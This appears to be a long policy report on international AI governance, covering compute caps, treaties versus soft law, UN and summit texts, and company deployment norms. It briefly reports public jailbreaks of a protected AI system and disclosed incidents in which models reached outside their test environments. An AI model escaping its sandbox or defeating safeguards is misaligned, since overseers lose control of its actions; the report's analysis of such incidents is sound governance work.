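| Specified progress in safety research | Closest to the actual danger | Hard to define and to verify |
| A joint international AI project | Less pressure to race | A state whose membership is required could block it |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Time to learn | The parties may never agree on them |

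The required research progress is hard to specify, even for a narrow risk. Finke describes 2025 work by Andy Zou and colleagues in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had treated the first result as proof of safety, governments would have raised the cap too early. Companies would also have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of any such condition, whether or not they met its purpose.

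He recommends postponing the question. The cap would apply from the start for five years, while a new organization drafted conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Any government could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. The notice period is there because a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up.

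This answers part of the objection. Under the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments studied the ozone layer without having to cut anything, whereas Finke's plan sets limits first and the parties argue while those limits are in force. Even if the agreement then collapsed, it could still have been worth making, because the parties would have had five years of slower development in which to do safety research.

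But the plan also gives an advantage to any government that wants the cap to end. Because an extension needs agreement, that government can end the cap by refusing one. If the cap instead stayed until everyone agreed to lift it, a government that wanted to hold back a rival could keep it in place indefinitely. Any default would favor one of these governments, so they would have to bargain over it at the start, when each could already guess which rule would suit it.

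One compromise is to let every party keep its own reason for cooperating. Finke would require the conditions to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harmful social upheaval, so the parties would not have to agree on which mattered most. But requiring all three would cause delay, and the government that stood to gain most from new AI would lose patience first. If each of three independent conditions had an even chance of being met within five years, the chance of meeting all three in that time would be one in eight.

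Shared reasons don't guarantee a lasting agreement either. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses in 1972, they had, by Adler's account, come to share a theory of why such defenses were dangerous. The United States left the treaty in 2002, although the theory had not been refuted. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and the United States said it needed protection from terrorists and hostile smaller states. Still, the treaty lasted 30 years, much longer than the five-year first term Finke proposes for a cap on AI.

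The argument that a norm is sturdier when governments support it for different reasons is also partly right. A government that stops fearing engineered pandemics may still support a cap on computing power because it fears unemployment. But varied reasons do more to keep a rule in place than to help governments change it, because each proposed change will serve some reasons and work against others. A computing cap would need frequent changes because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to review such thresholds every couple of months. The Antarctic claims clause, by contrast, has worked for more than 60 years without amendment.

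Finke's plan also only partly tests whether governments can cooperate while they disagree, because he assumes that the signatories already regard the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s and have similar expectations about AI's economic benefits. He thinks governments willing to negotiate a cap at all would probably see the danger that way. His position is therefore close to the stakes-first answer for the most demanding kind of agreement, although the signatories would still differ about which danger worried them most.

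Governments could avoid deciding when a limit should end by limiting something they never want. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, so a cap on it will eventually block harmless systems. A ban on AI that copies itself without permission or carries out serious cyberattacks on its own would need no end date if it described the danger accurately. Finke thinks such rules are possible but notes that nobody has yet defined these abilities precisely enough to stop a determined developer from getting around the definition.

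## How do shared principles become binding agreements?

Since 2019, governments have signed many joint texts on AI that endorse principles such as transparency, safety and human oversight. Nearly all are not legally binding, and the main treaty on how governments should handle AI is not yet in force. Supporters of the practice-first answer hope the principles will become binding rules. Skeptics suspect governments sign the texts because signing does not oblige them to do anything.

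### What principles do in an agreement

Governments can't regulate something together until they agree on what it is, so a shared text usually begins by defining its subject. The text's stated aims then affect how people interpret its rules. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, readers should interpret a treaty's words in context, including the preamble, and in light of the treaty's purpose.

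Suppose governments agree to test models "before release", and a company gives an untested model to 10,000 chosen customers and calls this a preview. The word "release" doesn't settle whether the company broke the rule. If the agreement's preamble lists protecting the public from untested systems as its aim, a tribunal has a good reason to count the preview as a release.

Principles can also determine what later negotiations cover. In the 1992 climate convention, governments accepted that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". In 1995 they relied on this principle to rule out new commitments for developing countries in the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol. The US Senate objected to this exemption by 95 votes to 0 in 1997, before the talks had finished. The principle had required very little of the United States in 1992, but it later helped keep the country out of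 the protocol.

Critics can cite a principle even if it has no legal force. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which none of the signatories regarded as a treaty, the Soviet Union and 34 other states promised to respect human rights. The next year, a group of dissidents in Moscow began publishing reports on how their government was breaking that promise. The authorities jailed several of them, but the promise made the Soviet human rights record a regular subject of talks between East and West.

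### How the OECD definition spread

The clearest path from AI principles to binding law starts at the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that all 36 members at the time and six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil, signed up to the principles in May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. The recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adopt it to do their best to carry it out.

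In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. This brought in China, India and Russia, which had not adopted the OECD text. The G20 supported the five principles but only "took note" of the OECD's advice on national policy. Diplomats use that phrase when they don't want to approve something.

The OECD's definition of an AI system was adopted more widely than its principles. The 2019 version described a system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. This fit chatbots poorly, because they write text and may follow objectives that nobody spelled out. In November 2023 the OECD changed the definition to a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The new version added "content" to the list of outputs and allowed objectives to be explicit or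 implicit.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI by a list of programming techniques. EU negotiators agreed on the main terms of the final law in December 2023, a month after the OECD revised its definition of AI, and the law's definition closely follows the OECD's new wording.

The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, also borrows the OECD's definition. In its explanatory report on the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) says it borrowed the text because common terms make it easier to cooperate and to fit different countries' laws together. The only difference in substance is that the convention has "may influence" where the OECD has "can influence". The OECD says that the United States and the United Nations use its definition too.

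Such a long sentence is unlikely to be repeated by coincidence, so the shared wording is strong evidence that a non-binding text influenced binding ones. But governments can copy a definition without accepting any particular duty. All three texts include a duty to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but its force varies greatly between them.

| Text | What it asks for | Consequence of ignoring it |
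|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Those who build or run AI should make people aware that they are interacting with it | Political criticism |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments should seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know this | A breach of international law, once the convention is in force, but one that is hard to prove |
| EU AI Act | Companies must design their systems so that people know this, unless it is obvious | A fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

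On this point the treaty is closer to the OECD's advice than to the EU's law. The EU might also have written its rule without the OECD principles, since its own expert group had called for something similar in April 2019, a month before they appeared.

Soft law is easier to update than a treaty. In May 2024 the OECD revised its principles to say that people should be able to override, repair or shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm. By contrast, an amendment to the Council of Europe's convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

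### The first AI treaty and what it leaves out

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, helped negotiate it, but China did not.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories to the convention as of 23 October 2026, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Only the EU had ratified it by then, in May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states, and takes effect between three and four months after the fifth. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

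Each party would have to take measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to assess risks, provide independent oversight, give people a way to complain, consider whether to ban some uses and report on all this within two years.

The convention's exemptions cover most of what rival powers compete over. National defense falls outside the convention, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A government could therefore race to build a powerful military model without breaching the convention.

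The convention covers private companies more loosely than public bodies. Each party must address the risks that companies create, but it may either apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Ukraine has chosen other measures, while Norway has chosen to apply the principles and the EU will do so through its AI Act.

China could not join the convention soon. It took no part in the negotiations, and the Council can invite such states only after the convention is in force and every existing party consents.

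### Resolutions, a panel and a dialogue

The United Nations' work on AI has included China from the start. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and each government co-sponsored the other's text. That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they pledged to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it.

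The General Assembly created both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the dialogue's task as "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". This mandate gives the meeting no power to negotiate rules.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries came to the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then listed four areas of emerging convergence. As UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarizes them, AI holds great promise if governments weigh it against the risks; divides in computing power, data and skills shape who benefits; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution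 can govern AI alone. Few governments, if any, would disagree with these points or have to change a policy because of them.

So far, each step on AI at the UN has produced a meeting or an institution but no duties for states. The climate talks began the same way. Governments created a scientific panel in 1988, received its first report in 1990 and signed a convention in 1992. The AI panel could likewise help prepare for a binding agreement, although its chairs declined to recommend any policies for fear of politicizing its evidence.

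The UN's scientific panel on AI has less time than the climate panel had. Participants in a discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues noted that the General Assembly had given the AI panel three years and had authorized only one more session of the UN's AI dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Some called the Geneva meeting a first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. One suggested that the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks.

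### Four summits and a shrinking text

The AI summits began with a small group of governments and a narrow subject, the dangers of frontier AI, but both have since changed. The New Delhi summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who stayed out | What they endorsed |
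|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Joint work on frontier risks, including "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended | Work toward shared thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI |
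| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No leading AI power | Wider access to AI and a set of voluntary projects |

The ministers in Seoul intended to have proposals for risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. The plan was the closest the summits have come to a common rule, because a threshold would have marked a level of danger that no developer should exceed without safeguards.

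The United States and Britain both rejected the Paris statement, but for different reasons, which a count of refusals would not show. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not say enough about national security.

The New Delhi Declaration regained the support of all of them. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists the United States, Britain and China among its supporters, along with enemies such as Russia and Ukraine or Iran and Israel. The declaration's wording made this possible. It never uses the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Governments "take note" of seven projects and documents, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a playbook on training workers, without saying whether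 they support them.

India's declaration has roughly three times as many endorsers as Bletchley's, but it doesn't mention dangerous AI systems, the original subject. India had good reasons to choose another subject, since many countries worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. But the omission means the declaration can't serve as the first draft of a rule about dangerous systems.

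The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that states end up cooperating more deeply if a few committed ones set strict terms and admit others later than if everyone writes the terms together. The AI summits have instead included many states from the start. However, a small group could not easily impose strict terms on AI, because the two countries it would most need are racing each other.

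### Do shared words hide disagreement?

AI principles were already similar before most governments had signed any. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. Of these, 73 mentioned transparency, 68 justice or fairness, 60 avoiding harm, 60 responsibility and 47 privacy. No principle appeared in all of them. The guidelines also differed widely on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice.

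More than a third of those guidelines came from the United States and Britain, and African and South American countries were almost absent. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues extended the search to 200 documents in 2023. The same themes were the most common, with transparency again first, and most of the documents still came from North America and Europe. Many of the organizations had also read one another's guidelines, so their similar lists were not all reached independently.

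The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt objected in 2019 that this apparent consensus could "hide deep political and normative disagreement". He compared AI with medicine, which also relies on a few broad principles. Those principles work because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and can draw on a long professional history. Doctors also have tested ways of turning principles into decisions, and licensing boards and courts can punish doctors who ignore the principles. AI developers had very little of this in 2019. The EU's AI Act has since provided some legal accountability within Europe.

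Mittelstadt was writing about developers, but his objection applies at least as well to governments. China agreed that those who build and run AI should respect "democratic values" when it endorsed the G20 principles. The Chinese Communist Party describes its system as a democracy, so it could endorse the phrase without conceding anything, while an American official could endorse the same phrase and mean it as a criticism of China.

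A more specific text doesn't always prevent this. In 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's organization for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which states that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. China was one of them, and its police use AI with one of the world's largest networks of public cameras. Chinese officials would presumably call that public security. The recommendation doesn't define mass surveillance or give anyone the authority to decide what counts.

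Sunstein's argument that people can write a constitution by agreeing on broad phrases may not answer Mittelstadt, because a constitution usually comes with courts that settle over the years what its phrases require. Neither UNESCO's recommendation nor the Council of Europe's convention creates a court. The convention's parties would have to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, with the help of a conference of the parties that can recommend an interpretation. That conference may matter more than the wording of the principles, because it would give governments a regular place to find out whether they mean the same thing by them.

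### A framework first, then protocols

A framework convention can make that kind of meeting permanent and give it an agenda. Governments first sign a treaty with aims, principles, a secretariat and a procedure for adopting protocols. They then negotiate the more demanding duties in protocols, and each state decides whether to ratify each one. The Vienna Convention and its Montreal Protocol followed this pattern, as did the UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol.

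This makes the first step easier, but a state can stop there. The US Senate approved the climate convention within months of its signing in 1992, but no president ever sent the Senate the Kyoto Protocol. A protocol can also take years to follow. The wait was two and a half years for ozone, more than five for climate and more than nine for tobacco, from the convention in 2003 to a protocol on smuggling in 2012.

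In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a framework convention for AI in a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Governments would commit to realizing and sharing AI's benefits, reducing risks on a global scale, and making legitimate decisions about the technology's future. Separate protocols would deal with specific problems, so governments could negotiate over an urgent danger before settling everything else.

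Its scope would be very different from that of the Council of Europe's convention, which is also a framework that allows for further instruments but concentrates on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Sharing benefits would appeal to the many governments that fear being left out. The third challenge is the hardest because Washington and Beijing disagree about who makes the decisions. They could probably agree on the word "legitimate", but the dispute would return as soon as a protocol needed a voting rule.

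The Montreal Protocol shows how much depends on the rule for changing an agreement. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. But the parties can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical already on the list, and the new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them. Under the original 1987 rule, the majority had to include two-thirds of the parties voting and represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. Binding votes helped the ozone rules keep pace with the science.

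An AI protocol could use the same device to lower a limit on computing power without a new round of ratification. Suppose the majority voting for a change had to represent half of the world's AI computing power. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, so the United States could block any change by itself but China could not. China would be very unlikely to accept that rule. If both countries had a veto, the limit would change only when both agreed, and the vote would add little to ordinary diplomacy.

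### Would a binding treaty change anything?

A treaty can bind governments without changing their behavior. In 1996 Downs, Rocke and Barsoom examined the finding that states comply with most of their treaties most of the time. Other scholars, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, had found this encouraging. They argued that most violations come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity, so help and discussion work better than punishment.

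Downs and his colleagues replied that states often comply because treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done, which is close to Keohane's test for cooperation.

Suppose a government would test eight of its country's ten frontier models without any treaty. If a treaty requires it to test eight, it complies fully but its behavior doesn't change. If a treaty instead requires it to test all ten and it tests nine, it breaks the treaty but tests one more model than it would have otherwise. Judging the treaties by compliance alone would favor the first, even though only the second increased testing.

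They also argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because a state that gives up more has more to gain by cheating. In the earlier race model, a state that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 got a payoff of 80 if it raced alone and 60 if both states showed restraint. A treaty would therefore need a penalty of more than 20 to keep that state from cheating on a partner that showed restraint, and no existing AI declaration carries any penalty.

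By this standard, the Council of Europe's convention looks shallow, at least for the EU. According to its explanatory report, the convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations, and a party may meet its duties by keeping measures it already has. The EU plans to implement the convention through a law it passed before ratifying. The convention could still affect countries with weaker laws, and it would make repealing protections later more awkward for any party, though a party can leave with three to four months' notice.

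Shallow agreements can also deepen, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones will. The Vienna Convention committed governments to very little, yet five years later they had agreed to end the use of CFCs.

### How often soft law hardens

In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set out the case for starting with soft law. Soft law is quicker to negotiate, and it lets governments learn what a rule would mean in practice before it binds them. This is most useful when nobody knows how a technology will develop. The table lists some prominent successes and failures.

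| Subject | Non-binding text | Later treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Universal Declaration, 1948 | Two covenants, 1966 |
| Outer space | Declaration of principles, 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
| Nuclear accidents | Guidelines on sharing information, 1985 | Convention on early notification, 1986 |
| Trade in dangerous chemicals | Voluntary consent procedure, 1989 | Rotterdam Convention, 1998 |
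| Forests | Forest Principles, 1992 | None |
| Human cloning | UN declaration, 2005 | None |
| AI and human rights | OECD principles, 2019 | Council of Europe convention, 2024, not yet in force |

These cases show that soft law can lead to a treaty but doesn't always. They can't show how often it does, and no reliable figure exists. A fair count would have to include the thousands of declarations that were forgotten because nothing came of them. Even where a treaty followed, the declaration may not have caused it, since governments that already wanted a treaty may have started with a declaration because it was easier to agree on.

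The nuclear case shows one way an early voluntary text can help. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what governments should tell each other about a release of radiation. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not alert its neighbors, and the world began to learn of the accident two days later, after Swedish monitors detected the fallout. The guidelines had failed to change behavior, but they gave negotiators a draft to work from, and by September the negotiators had finished a binding convention. An agreed definition of an AI incident, or a tested procedure for reporting one, could be useful in the same way after a serious accident, even if governments ignored it beforehand.

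Soft law can also hinder binding agreements. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argued in 2010 that when powerful states disagree about who should gain from a set of rules, they may write competing texts and use one to weaken another. AI diplomacy has begun to look like this. The American-led statement on pro-growth AI and the founding agreement of China's WAICO appeared three weeks apart in the summer of 2026. A government that dislikes a principle in one text can increasingly cite another that omits it.

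## What do common deployment norms add?

Governments that promote rival texts on AI can still expect similar conduct from the companies that build it. By late 2026, five leading American developers had agreed to let the US government examine their models before release, and the EU, California and China each required companies to document the safety of some AI systems. No treaty required any of this. These companies and governments were following or enforcing deployment norms, some of which have become law in individual jurisdictions. Such norms have to spread across borders by other means.

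### How a norm spreads without a treaty

Sometimes a practice spreads as a convention, which each party follows because the others do. Security researchers in many countries label software flaws with numbers from a single list, because a label is useful only if other people recognize it. A standard format for test results could spread the same way, and nobody would have to enforce it, because a company that used its own format would mostly make its results harder to compare.

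Testing takes time and money, so a company may accept it only when enough competitors do. In 1978 the American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much the spread of a practice can depend on one participant. To adapt his example, suppose one of ten companies tests its models whatever the others do. A second tests if at least one other company does, a third if at least two do, and so on. All ten end up testing. If the second company instead waits for two others, only the first ever tests, although nine of the ten have the same attitudes as before. A norm that hardly anyone follows may therefore be close to general acceptance, and outsiders would find that hard to tell. Companies that commit together don't have to wait for one another.

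Reputation can also give a company a reason to follow a norm, as long as the company cares about its future. Suppose skipping a month of tests gains it 10, but the lost trust reduces its gains by 2 at every later release. It will test if it expects more than five later releases. If it believes its next model will decide the race, later releases hardly matter to it, and its reputation gives it little reason to test what may be the most dangerous model.

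Market access spreads EU rules abroad through companies that want European customers, a process the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". If testing one model to the European standard is cheaper than building a separate version for Europe, buyers everywhere get the tested model. Rules about how models are used spread less easily, because a company can switch off a feature in one region. It can also withhold a model from a region, as Meta did in Europe in 2024 with some of its models, citing uncertainty over the rules.

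Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) described how norms spread among states in three stages. First, activists or officials, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments. Once enough have joined, others adopt the norm in a cascade, as much for legitimacy and esteem as from conviction. In the last stage, officials and professionals follow the norm without debating it. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of states, provided these include the ones whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose. About 60 governments supported a ban on landmines in May 1997, and more than 120 signed one that December.

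Their examples are mostly norms that succeeded, so the theory describes cascades better than it predicts them. A third of the world's states could adopt a testing norm for frontier AI and achieve very little, because most states have no frontier developer and the critical ones are the United States and China.

### Why release rules are easier to share and harder to keep

A government can say what checks it expects before an AI system is released without saying which country should lead the world afterward. Its rule can be narrow, covering only hacking tests, for example, and officials can revise it the next year. Governments can also want the same check for different reasons, just as Sunstein's judges can agree on a ruling without agreeing on the reasons for it.

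But the temptation to break the rule returns with every new model. A company can cut a week from its tests without anyone outside noticing, whereas leaving a treaty is public. Complying also becomes a greater sacrifice as a race gets closer, because waiting 30 days uses up about a seventh of a developer's lead if it is seven months ahead of its nearest rival, and all of it if it is one month ahead.

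In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision publicly. Under this clause, OpenAI's restraint depends partly on its competitors' restraint, as in the assurance game.

### Four candidate norms

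Testing for dangerous capabilities before release is the most widely accepted candidate norm. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share models with the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second channel, run partly by the National Security Agency (NSA). The order's 30-day window ends when a company releases the model to "other trusted partners", which can be well before public release.

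Since 2023, China has required companies to assess and register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. Under the technical standard for these assessments, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, many of which concern politics, discrimination or other forbidden content. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China could easily adapt this system to restrict models for safety reasons. For now, the US and China both expect models to be checked before release, but they check mostly for different things.

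Extra scrutiny above a threshold is also common, though the thresholds differ. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's threshold is 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore exceeds only the EU threshold. Fixed thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first requires 10²⁶ operations would require only 10²⁵ about 27 months later.

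A capability threshold avoids this problem but needs a reliable test. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models count, using a classified measure of hacking ability. OpenAI sets its own thresholds. In September it said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, but that it would still release the model broadly and at first limit the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

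Reporting serious incidents is a less established norm. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Where reporting is required, the deadlines vary. The EU's code allows between two and fifteen days for a first report, depending on the harm. California allows fifteen days, or one day if people are in imminent danger, and New York's law will allow three days.

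In incident-reporting rules, the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53, California's frontier AI law, did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident in the summer of 2026. The law makes loss of control over a model reportable if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that only exposes data can fall outside it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta nevertheless disclosed cases in which their models had reached outside their test environments. This suggests that a reporting norm has some force beyond the law, but nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they did not disclose.

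Staged or restricted access means giving a model, or its most dangerous abilities, to a few users before everyone else. It lets hospitals and banks repair their software before attackers get the same tool. OpenAI plans to do this with Astra, and under the June order the government offers to help companies choose the early users. The practice is well established among American developers of closed models, whose customers reach the model through the company's computers.

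### Which texts bind, and who can tell

The main texts overlap a good deal in substance and differ more in whether anyone outside a company can see if it complies.

| Text | Does it bind? | What it covers | How outsiders see compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | No | Severe risks from frontier models, before and after release | Companies publish their own safety frameworks |
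| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | No | The G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, including testing and security | The OECD publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire but does not audit them |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it binds | For the most capable models, the four extreme risks | Companies report to the EU's AI Office, which can demand information and impose fines |
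| Chinese measures on generative AI, 2023, and their technical standard | The measures bind; the standard guides regulators | AI services for the public in China, mainly their content | Regulators publish lists of registered services |
| Chinese AI safety governance framework, 2025 | No | Many risks, including loss of control | No reporting system |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for companies that earn over $500 million a year | Companies publish frameworks and report incidents to the state; fines reach $1 million |
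| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Large frontier developers | Companies publish safety plans and report incidents; fines reach $3 million |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | They can't; the framework is unpublished |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third American state with such a law. All three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Even the strictest American laws therefore mostly make companies describe and follow their own rules. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

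Companies choose among these texts. Meta refused to sign the EU's code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, although the AI Act applies to both. The first companies to answer the Hiroshima questionnaire, which grew out of a G7 process, were mainly Japanese and American.

The US framework is an odd norm because outsiders can't read it. Officials completed it in August 2026, and it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Secrecy stops the norm from spreading through convention, because companies can't imitate a practice they haven't seen, and through reputation, because foreign governments can't tell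 whether an American developer is departing from it.

### Do companies keep such commitments?

At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Publishing a framework is the easiest of these promises to keep and to check, but according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not done so by November 2025.

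Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was meeting them. Each side could defend its view because the commitments set no deadline for publishing safety documents and don't specify whether an experimental version counts as a release.

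The most systematic evidence is about earlier promises, which companies made to the Biden White House starting in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The top six all scored at least 66 percent and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

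A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero might still guard its weights well. High scores are also ambiguous. Companies that signed in the first round scored higher than later ones, which the study attributes to their practices already fitting the commitments. If so, the commitments did more to identify careful companies than to make companies more careful.

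Other industries have had mixed results with shared safety norms. After a leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety code called Responsible Care. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were reducing pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The code had no outside inspections or penalties at the time, so a careless company could benefit from the other members' reputation. American nuclear operators did better after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They founded an institute that inspects every plant and compares its results with those of other plants. The institute is backed by a federal regulator that can shut plants down.

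The White House accord of 29 September 2026 follows some of that structure. Its six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed on internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

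The companies have since promised to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on time and still not have a completed audit a year later.

An industry body with enforcement powers would be closer to the nuclear model. In September, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an organization to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. This private body can fine American stockbrokers or expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises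 it.

### Two rivals and a dangerous discovery

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies published the same statement about the discovery on 5 December 2026. Neither would describe the weaknesses fully, but the statement said that they were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers (Anthropic, 2026).

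Both companies had followed the same steps. They promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact timeline. They are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both will move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

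Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Together, the two cases suggest a rule of publishing the method unless people are exposed to the attack.

Security researchers already follow a similar norm for software flaws, which no treaty created. They tell the maker privately, give it time to repair the flaw, often 90 days, and then publish. A weakness in the mathematics itself has no single maker to tell, so the two companies went to their government. They have not set a date for publishing the methods.

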